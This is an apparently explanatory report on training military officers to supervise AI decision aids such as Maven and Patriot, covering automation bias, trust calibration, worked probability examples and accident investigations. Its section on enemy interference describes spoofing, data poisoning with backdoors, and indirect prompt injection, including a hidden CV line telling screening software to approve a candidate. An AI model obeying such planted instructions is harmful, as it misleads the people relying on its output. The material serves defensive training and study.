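# Training military officers to supervise AI decision aids under adversarial conditions

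## What officers supervise and how an enemy can interfere with it

A military decision aid, also called a decision-support system, is software that gives an officer an assessment or recommendation, which the officer may accept or reject. Armed forces use these aids to find targets in imagery, rank incoming threats and draft plans. The officer is still accountable for the decision, so the services have to teach officers when to trust the software. They do this partly through professional military education (academies, staff colleges and war colleges) and partly through wargames and field exercises. Unlike most civilian users, officers face an opponent who wants the aid to fail and can choose when to interfere with it.

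Decision aids are older than the current wave of AI. In the 1980s the US military fielded Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships. Both contained expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Newer aids learn patterns from data instead. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have software scan drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. By September 2026 all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world, were using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

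### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle at the edge of a wood. The picture enters Maven along with data from many other sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures of objects such as tanks and launchers finds the vehicle and labels it. A yellow box appears around the vehicle on the analyst's screen.

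The analyst checks the label, and a few clicks turn the box into a "detection" and move it into a workflow. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated this sequence in public in March 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The software then proposes aircraft or launchers that could strike the vehicle, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Someone picks one, the chain of command approves the request, and the system sends the target data and fire order to the unit. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, describes a stage that the demonstration covered only briefly, in which soldiers narrow the possible targets to the lawful and valid ones and rank those before assigning any to a firing unit.

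The corps tried an early form of this in 2020 at a base in North Carolina. Software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a message went to a rocket launcher, as OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts.

The officer who chooses the launcher sees different information from the analyst. The distance and fuel figures are correct whether the vehicle is a tank or a plywood copy, so a mistake at the yellow box can reach the fire order unless somebody goes back to the photograph. Far fewer people are now available to do that. Probasco found that about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell could match a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention if all 20 people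 did nothing else.

Officers may also check less because they assume the machine has already checked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this among the risks of such systems, along with pressure from above to further cut the time and people involved in a decision. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, makes a similar observation about the system in use. Commanders make the final decision, she says, but the process beneath it now moves so fast that the ability to verify is eroding (GZERO Media, 2026).

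### The main types of aid

Maven's yellow box is an example of target identification, which is the easiest kind of advice to check, at least in principle, because the officer can look at the picture.

Threat ranking orders tracks, the moving objects that a radar follows, by the danger they pose. Patriot is a fielded example. Its crew has no photograph of a track and must judge it by its speed, height, course and electronic identification, often within a minute or two. Patriot can also engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if its operators switch that mode on. It is then no longer strictly a decision aid, because the crew doesn't accept or reject advice and can only try to intervene in time.

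The newest type is planning with language models, programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. Maven, again the fielded example, uses them to help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action, CSIS reports, citing what Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, told Manson. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025 and lists language models among the tools it uses for targeting, planning and faster decisions, according to Janes, the defence publisher. The model may be replaced with little change to what officers see on the screen, and their experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, had done this work in the American system, but in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms and told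 its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon products.

A draft plan is also hard to check, because no photograph can show what an enemy commander will do next week. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that language models produce confident false statements and made-up justifications that suit the user's expectations. It cites research in which explanations of this kind made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. An officer can more easily question a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators than a prediction that "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", because the officer can ask, for example, how many cases there were.

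### Relying on an aid, and ceasing to

Engineers call the officer's job supervisory control, which means setting goals, monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. A Patriot crew does this when it sets the conditions under which the system may fire, watches the radar tracks and stops an engagement that looks wrong.

Supervisors can rely on a decision aid too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. An officer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, for instance by firing at a track that the software has marked hostile even though the pilot has just identified himself on the radio. An officer makes an error of omission by missing something the aid fails to flag, as when an analyst overlooks a parked launcher because the software drew no yellow box in that stretch of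 imagery and the analyst skipped it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an aid's advice when following it would have been better. An artillery officer shows it by rejecting a correct detection because the software mistook a lorry for a tank a few days earlier.

Calibrated trust lies between overtrust and undertrust. It is reliance that matches how accurate the aid is in the current conditions. An officer with calibrated trust might readily accept tank detections over open ground in clear weather but ask for a second sensor when it snows. A classifier trained on European winter scenes may fail in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail when a unit can get only blurred ones. Probasco reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

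An officer can trust a recommendation, override it, or abandon the aid. Trusting means acting on the recommendation or, when the aid flags nothing, carrying on as though nothing were there. Overriding means rejecting one recommendation while continuing to use the aid. Abandoning means no longer using the aid and doing the task another way. Partial measures are also possible. For example, Maven's users can deselect particular types of data, so a staff that doubts one feed can drop it and keep the rest.

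A single contradiction, such as a radio call that does not fit the label on a track, is enough reason to override an aid, but abandoning it requires a judgement about the aid as a whole. That decision usually also requires a more senior officer, because someone must find the people and time for the fallback. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders keep any deployment of an aid reversible and decide beforehand on the criteria for continuing it. They compare this to how commanders already tighten or loosen the rules for using weapons as a situation changes. A shorter summary of the same advice from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where several of them work, leaves commanders to decide when, where and in what context to use an aid. The advice is sound but incomplete. A cell of 20 cannot do by hand the work that once took 2,000 people, so if it abandons the aid, it will also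 strike far fewer targets.

### What an enemy can do

Security specialists usually sort attacks on AI by the attacker's aim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks that keep users from getting timely and reliable service, attacks that make a system produce wrong output, and attacks that extract secrets. An officer at a screen cannot see an attacker's aim, so for training it is more useful to sort interference by what the officer would see. This approach leaves out the theft of secrets, which may not change the system's advice.

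**False inputs.** Spoofing means feeding false signals or appearances to sensors or software so that the aid reports something untrue. The officer sees a normal display with a wrong item on it or an item missing. A good decoy fools the officer as well as the software, and only a different kind of sensor is likely to expose it. Other alterations fool only the software. Researchers have changed stop signs so that a vision system read them as speed-limit signs, and in a case like that an officer who opens the original image has a fair chance of catching the error. In The Forge, an Australian defence department site, Shaza Arif recommends using several independent kinds of data so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. Arif also notes that tampered data damages systems that fuse many sources. The sources must actually be independent, because an officer who sees only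 the fused picture may otherwise mistake one false report for several that agree.

In **data poisoning**, an enemy corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or draws on, to cause later errors. Crude poisoning makes the aid worse at everything, so its users may notice. Targeted poisoning causes errors in a few chosen cases. A "backdoor" causes them only when a particular pattern appears in the input, and until then the aid performs normally. Arif's naval example is a sonar classifier that can no longer tell friendly ships from hostile ones. The aid's good record misleads the officer, because months of correct answers are evidence of how it performs in ordinary conditions but almost none of how it will perform in the case the enemy has prepared.

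**Hostile instructions hidden in text.** Specialists call this threat to language models indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The software is supposed to assess the CV, but it obeys the hidden line instead. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which engineers could fix because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model has no such separation, since it takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

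Military decision aids take in a lot of text written by outsiders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media and material pulled directly from the internet among a typical system's inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have used hidden instructions to produce false summaries and to suppress particular sources, with effects that "may not be obvious to the end user". A staff officer would see a fluent summary with something left out, and would have to read the originals to find the gap, which is the work the summary was meant to save. David C advises limiting what the software can do after it has read untrusted text, but this is a job for designers and does little for an officer who already has a false summary.

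**Lost links or computing power.** Denial means making the aid unavailable or too slow, for example by jamming its links or destroying its computers. The officer sees a frozen map, an error message or a long wait. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud service, including some intelligence work with Claude. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* makes clear that it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work (Kahn, 2026). The strikes therefore show that data centres are exposed to attack, but not how a headquarters copes without them.

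### Why an outage and a deception are different problems

An officer whose screen goes blank knows that something is wrong and has to work out how long to wait, what to switch to, and who still remembers how to do the work by hand. Instructors can prepare officers for this by cutting the connection partway through an exercise and making the staff carry on.

During a deception, the screen looks as it does when the aid is working well, so the officer has to become suspicious before any of those questions arise. The aid will seldom help with this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong, mostly do not exist yet, and that an image classifier can report a wrong answer with high confidence. The soldiers noticed a decline in bad weather because it spoiled many images and the errors became obvious.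 Officers cannot count on noticing a deception that way, because an enemy can confine it to one convoy on one night.

Suspicion also slows decisions, because every cross-check takes time. An officer who doubts all recommendations equally will reject many good ones, which is algorithm aversion again. Practice at working through outages does not obviously teach officers which recommendations to doubt, so an officer who is excellent at restoring a headquarters after a blackout could still approve a strike on a decoy.

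Denial and deception can overlap. When a link fails, a map may go on showing the last known positions, and a busy officer may read them as current. Jamming can cut off an accurate sensor and leave a spoofed one running. Some deceptions are also meant to be noticed. If an enemy fills the display with absurd tracks and the staff respond by switching off an otherwise sound aid, the enemy has denied them the aid without cutting a link.

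## Theory: when a supervisor should trust, override or abandon an aid

When an enemy deceives a decision aid, the officer supervising it must become suspicious with little help from the screen. This is hard even without an enemy, because of the Catch-22 of supervisory control. Armed forces install an aid because it does some task better than people can, and then ask a person to judge when it is wrong. An officer who could reliably do that unaided would have little need of the aid.

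In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators who supervise computers in industrial plants can face "an impossible task". The computer applies its rules faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only ask whether it looks acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, the operator has no good standard for judging them.

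Automation also erodes the skills that a supervisor needs to take over. Something has usually gone wrong when a supervisor has to step in, so the job takes more skill than normal, yet the supervisor has had less practice than a manual operator. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that an operator has about 15 seconds to veto an engagement in Patriot's automatic mode.

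John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and grew less optimistic. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". He adds that such a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Most of his experience is with engagements that last seconds or minutes. A staff with six hours to examine a draft plan has a better chance of supervising reliably, although the plan is harder to check.

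### Why a better aid is harder to watch

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A more reliable aid makes errors rarer, so each one takes longer to find. Suppose a check takes one minute and always exposes an error. If the aid is wrong once in 20 recommendations, the officer finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 500, finding an error takes more than eight hours. An officer with other work to do will reasonably check less, and will then be less prepared for the error that matters. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites an experiment with a simulated command post which found that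 more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

The problem persists in newer software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention. A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the actions.

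One remedy is to make people do the task by hand at intervals. Bainbridge suggests a short period in each shift, and Cummings and colleagues describe switching the automation off for a set time every hour. This would preserve officers' skills and keep them familiar with the situation, but they would not learn from it which recommendations to doubt.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

An officer may also look at contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the user never consults the contrary evidence, although it is readily available. Suppose the software marks a track hostile while the pilot is identifying himself on the radio. An officer who fires without listening shows weak bias, and one who hears the pilot and still fires shows strong bias.

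The paper's clearest examples come from medicine. In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with the help of software. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8%, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. In another experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 cases, they replaced their own estimate with a contradictory one from the AI, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

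A sceptic could argue that the pathologists behaved rationally, because someone who is unsure of an estimate and has had good results from the software has a reason to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibrated trust depends on what the system can do, regardless of how confident the user feels. Their example is a loan officer who accepts a scoring program's verdict on an applicant with irregular income, despite knowing that the program has seen few such applicants. The reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because deferring led to both good and bad changes, which could be told apart only by their outcomes.

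Officers with weak bias need training that builds the habit of looking for contrary evidence, while those with strong bias need practice in weighing the evidence they find. Neither kind of training would help an officer much if a decoy fooled every available sensor. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term automation bias only when the user could realistically have recognised contrary evidence, so by their definition this officer is mistaken but not biased.

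A supervisor should be especially careful when an aid reports nothing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that a model with a narrow task may omit hazards outside it, and that a person who trusts the model is unlikely to notice the omission. For example, an aid built to detect tanks may not mark a minefield.

### A worked example

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, sets a standard for how much weight to give an alert. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to treat the person and the aid as two detectors whose evidence the person combines. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to a choice between engaging and aborting. The best threshold for engaging depends on how common targets are, how well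 the detector separates them from everything else, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A hypothetical air-defence aid monitors tracks, one in ten of which is hostile. It raises an alert on 95% of hostile tracks and correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 tracks, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. An alert is therefore right 95 times in 140, or 68% of the time. This is well below 95% because harmless tracks are much more common than hostile ones.

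Suppose that a wrong engagement does four times as much harm as a miss, and count a miss as one unit of harm. If *p* is the chance that a track is hostile, the expected harm is *p* from holding fire and 4(1 − *p*) from firing. Firing does less expected harm only when *p* is above 80%, so the officer should engage only above that threshold, and an alert alone is not enough. Engaging on every alert would be worse than never firing, because the 45 wrong engagements and 5 misses would do 185 units of harm, while missing all 100 hostile tracks would do 100.

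If the track may instead be a ballistic missile heading for a city, failing to engage a real one might do four times as much harm as a wrong engagement. The threshold for firing is then a 20% probability that the threat is real, and the officer should fire on the alert.

At the earlier 80% threshold, the officer needs more evidence. A second sensor might provide an independent check that is 80% accurate on both hostile and harmless tracks. It would confirm 76 of the 95 true alerts and 9 of the 45 false ones. Of these 85 confirmed alerts, 89% are right, so the officer can engage when the check confirms the alert. If the check contradicts the alert, the chance that the track is hostile drops to 35%, and the officer should override the aid. This rule results in a loss of 60 units per 1,000 tracks.

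The same check deserves much less weight when the aid gives no alert. If the aid clears a track and the check marks it hostile, the aid is right 171 times in 175, so the officer has good reason to set the check aside. But an officer who sets aside a contrary check after an alert, and fires, shows strong automation bias and will be wrong 36 times in 55.

This follows a general rule in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) that a person should accept a target more readily after an alert and less readily without one. People tend to adjust too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews experiments in which participants did not move their thresholds far enough to account for how often signals occurred or the consequences of errors. In simulated production tasks, participants gave more weight to better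 warnings, but generally still too little.

### What spoofing does to the numbers

Suppose an enemy now spoofs the radar so that the aid clears only 70% of harmless tracks. It still catches 95% of hostile ones, but false alerts rise from 45 to 270.

| Evidence that a track is hostile | Chance it is hostile, normal conditions | Chance it is hostile, under spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 68% | 26% |
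| Alert confirmed by an independent check | 89% | 58% |
| Alert "confirmed" by a check that reads the same feed | 68% | 26% |

An independent check still helps, but an alert it confirms is right only 58% of the time, which is too low to justify firing. A check that reads the spoofed feed repeats the aid's mistake and adds no information. An alert confirmed that way is right 26% of the time, but the officer still believes the figure is 89%. Engaging on every such alert would produce a loss of 1,085 units per 1,000 tracks, about 18 times the loss from the same rule in normal conditions with a sound check.

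A much weaker attack would make the officer's rule unsafe. Even with an independent check, the chance that a confirmed alert is correct falls below 80% if the share of harmless tracks the aid correctly clears drops from 95% to below about 89%. An officer would have trouble noticing so small a change. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research in which people and machines gained most from working together on complex, uncertain tasks where they made different errors. An officer would therefore benefit from knowing which sensors feed the aid before choosing one to check it.

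A rise in alerts can indicate either spoofing or a real raid. Spoofing at this level raises the number from 140 to 365 per 1,000 tracks. A sound aid would also produce 365 alerts during a real raid in which 35% of tracks are hostile, and 91% of those alerts would be correct. To tell the two apart, the officer needs outside information, such as whether other units report aircraft in the same place.

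### When to abandon the aid

Whether to abandon the aid depends on the probability *q* that it is under attack. Suppose the aid is 95% accurate normally and 40% accurate under attack, while the officer is 80% accurate alone. The aid's average accuracy is 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q*, or 0.95 − 0.55*q*. If all errors are equally serious, the officer does better alone once this falls below 0.80, which happens when *q* exceeds 0.15/0.55, or about 27%.

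At a 30% chance of attack, the officer should stop using the aid rather than wait for proof, even though the aid is probably sound.

The threshold also depends on how accurate the officer is without the aid. If lack of practice has cut that accuracy to 70%, abandoning the aid improves results only when the probability of an attack is above 45%. If the officer has time to judge only half the tracks by hand and gets 80% of those right, overall accuracy is 40%, counting unjudged tracks as errors. Abandoning the aid would then not improve accuracy even if an attack were certain.

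Confirmed errors should raise the officer's estimate of *q*. In this example, an error is 12 times as likely under attack (60%) as in normal conditions (5%). An officer who starts at 5% should move to 39% after one confirmed error, and so abandon the aid. An officer who starts at 1% should move to only 11%, and would need a second error to pass the threshold. At a quiet base where the chance of attack is one in a thousand, one error raises the estimate to about 1%, and abandoning the aid would be algorithm aversion. Confirmed correct answers should lower the estimate, but not if the enemy is saving the deception for a single convoy.

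### What the example assumes

The officer in this example knows how common hostile tracks are, how accurate the aid and the check are, and how much an attack would degrade them. Real officers have rough estimates at best, and the figures under attack are the hardest to get. The example also assumes that every track is equally difficult. In practice, poor weather or an unusual aircraft may cause the aid and a separate sensor to make the same mistake, even if they share no equipment. The calculations also ignore the time a check takes, which matters if the officer has only 15 seconds, and they treat an attack as either fully present or absent.

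The largest omission from these numbers is the enemy's response. An enemy who knows that officers abandon an aid after two errors can limit the deception to one error, or cause two harmless errors so that officers switch off a sound aid. The numbers are more useful as a guide to what officers should ask than as a formula to apply in a command post. For example, officers should ask what else could have produced an alert and whether their check depends on the same feed as the aid.

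Officers also cannot estimate an aid's accuracy without understanding how it works. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews in which 29 Patriot soldiers ranked eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. Incomplete understanding of the system ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias ranked second lowest, at 3.0. The rankings reflect the soldiers' own impressions, so they do not show that automation bias is rare. The warrant officers, who are the system's technical specialists, worried about automation bias more than the others, which may mean that people need to know a system well to see how it could mislead them.

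### Why instructors seed failures

Officers need to see an aid fail to learn what failure looks like, but a good aid seldom fails by chance. If it fails in 2% of independent training runs, a trainee has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no failure in 50 runs. About a quarter of trainees will see two or more. A trainee would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Enemy deceptions will not occur in a classroom by chance. Instructors therefore have to use seeded failures, which are errors or outages deliberately built into a scenario. If they seed one run in five, a trainee would see an average of ten seeded failures in 50 runs.

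The objection is that trainees will learn the wrong failure rate. Suppose they conclude from those runs that the aid is only 80% accurate on both hostile and harmless tracks. They would then calculate that an alert confirmed by the independent check is right 64% of the time, when it is actually right 89% of the time. They would therefore refuse to fire, and the training would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion.

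Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a computer whose failure rate has been artificially raised. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. But her warning was about monitoring a working system, and she recommended simulators to give people experience of improbable events. Instructors can also tell trainees that the aid fails far more often in the exercise than in real use, and give them the real rate. Hawley and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that training should cover how reliable a system is, what makes it unreliable and how the situation affects it. Experiments are needed to test whether trainees can learn to recognise failures at the raised rate while remembering the real one.

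Another option is to have people check the aid's work more often without changing its failure rate. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* proposes sending a regular sample of automatically handled cases to a person for review. This would not give officers a false impression of the aid, but at a 2% failure rate they would find nothing wrong in 49 out of 50 reviews.

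Instructors can only seed failures they have thought of. Bainbridge observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, similarly contrast training that limits people to the required performance with training that extends what they can do. If every seeded failure is a frozen map, trainees will mainly learn to deal with frozen maps. Varying the failures, and including some runs in which a suspicious alert turns out to be correct, would give them more practice at working out whether anything is wrong.

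## Accident investigations: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Instructors can build only the failures they have thought of into an exercise, but they can draw others from real accidents. Three shootdowns by American air-defence crews have shaped much of the thinking about how to train supervisors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot crews relied on a system that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew did not act on the correct information their system gave them.

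### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST's archive of American diplomats' recollections. The ship's Aegis computers had recorded everything the radar detected, so Admiral Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the data with what the crew remembered (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

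The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to keep the other on target that books fell off the desks. Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile's impact.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft answer an electronic query with a code, and Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout. When it took off, a sailor selected it on a device that reads these codes, but the device kept querying the area around the airfield after the plane had moved on. It apparently picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced a possible F-14 fighter, and a crewmate typed that label onto the track on the large screen. Aegis, which matches codes to tracks,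 never attached a military code to this one, but from then on the crew saw the mistaken label alongside accurate radar data.

The second mistake concerned altitude. Aegis showed the plane climbing all the way. The captain received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, when the sailor who managed the air picture began to report that it was descending. By the end the sailor was shouting. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the small read-out on his console, which would have shown the altitude rising. The large screen the captain was watching didn't display altitude. He gave the order to fire within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent.

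Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning the sailor was so sure he was tracking an F-14 on an attack run that he unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation, that the sailor confused altitude with range, which really was falling, as he read them out.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. This resembles algorithm aversion, but only loosely, because Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and nobody consciously rejected its altitude figure. The adviser trusted his colleagues and did not look at the figure. Training this crew to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped, and might have made matters worse.

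Some people read the evidence correctly. One officer stood and told the captain that the aircraft was possibly a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. On the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, crew members identified the aircraft as a regular flight, although the officer they told did not remember hearing them. The captain of the Sides judged that it was no threat, partly because it was not emitting radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. His decision was easier because the plane was heading for the Vincennes.

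Even with the recordings, senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and approaching. So a better reading of the display might not have saved the airliner.

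The recordings also showed that the crew's memories were unreliable. Several people remembered the plane at about 7,800 feet shortly before or at the moment of firing. It was then at nearly 13,000 feet, and it passed 7,800 feet as it fell, about half a minute after the missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe's first public statement had described the airliner as diving. An investigator with only interviews might well have blamed Aegis.

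### What the Navy did next

The shootdown led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, traces the programme to both the Vincennes and the USS Stark, a frigate that an Iraqi jet hit with missiles in 1987. The Stark's crew had made the opposite error by failing to defend the ship. The Navy therefore needed training that helped crews avoid both errors, and could not simply tell them to be slower to fire.

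Researchers spent seven years testing training methods and a new decision-support display separately, then two years preparing and running a trial of the two together. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the trial. The full set of training methods would have taken about twelve and a half hours. Of the 77 learning objectives, the team kept those for decision-making and teamwork and gave lower priority to 11 on managing stress. The resulting course took five and a half hours.

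The training began with two and a half hours at a computer, where students worked through short, ambiguous episodes and learned a common vocabulary for discussing decisions. A half-hour workshop then taught them to recognise good teamwork and failures of teamwork, such as not passing on information a colleague needs.

The team practised together for the last two and a half hours. Members ran a scenario while observers noted what they did, then watched a replay that an instructor could pause at the critical moments. The replay showed what had been in the air, so students could compare it with what they had believed. They also discussed their teamwork. For a second scenario, the student playing the captain led the review, with little help from the instructor.

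A replay of this kind directly addresses the Vincennes error. A sailor who reported a descent can see that the altitude was rising, and the adviser can see that he passed on the report without checking it.

The trial was to compare eight six-person teams that had the course and the display with eight that had neither. The participants were experienced naval officers training to become department heads. Each team would face four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Raters would score whether it took the right actions at the right time and how well its members worked together. The researchers also planned to measure how the captain and his deputy ranked threats, how hard everyone felt they were working, and where the deputy looked on the screen.

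Johnston and colleagues write that earlier TADMUS experiments, mostly with teams of three or five, had improved performance under stress, and McCarthy and colleagues also report gains for individuals and teams. These summaries suggest that the training helped, but they do not establish how much. Only four teams had completed the final trial when Johnston and colleagues described it.

The trained teams also had a new display and an extra day of preparation, so a better score could have come from the training, the display or the extra day. Five teams had already tried the display without the training, but this would help only a little in separating the effects. With eight teams in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about one and a half standard deviations. Raters had also struggled to agree on scores in earlier work, and the researchers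 had to redesign the scoring.

The test had a more serious gap for officers whose aid may be fed misleading data. The new display and the ship simulator ran side by side without exchanging data, and role players dealt with any small discrepancies between them. This was sensible for testing the display's value, but the teams had no reason to practise looking for disagreements between the two screens, which are one of the few signs of deception an officer might get.

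### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley recalls that the early guidance for Patriot crews was not to use this mode, because lower airspace is more crowded and objects there are harder to identify. In 1991 crews used it against Iraq's Scud missiles, which were too fast to handle manually. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and the Army came home very confident in the system.

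In the first shootdown of 2003, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. The battery fired and destroyed the Tornado.

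Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Hawley reconstructs it as follows. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from the battalion's control post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

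Patriot's newest interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. In this case there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

The Army laboratory's 2007 reports describe the F/A-18 as misclassified, like the Tornado, but in Hawley's later account the track did not correspond to any object. The difference matters for training. An officer might catch a misclassification by checking an aircraft's speed, course and code, but in the case Hawley describes, the officer would have had to suspect that the track itself was false.

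The standby arrangement was a reasonable attempt to keep a person in control, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order that prepared the launchers also authorised them to fire. The tactical director needed to know what his order would do, as well as whether the track was real. This fits the Patriot soldiers' ranking of incomplete understanding as their most harmful problem.

A later Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board knew the track was false when it judged how much evidence he had. He had worked through that evidence in seconds, believing a missile was coming. Hawley adds that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

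The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so in practice the Air Force had abandoned the system. The decision did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but it might have done great harm if Iraq had had more to fire.

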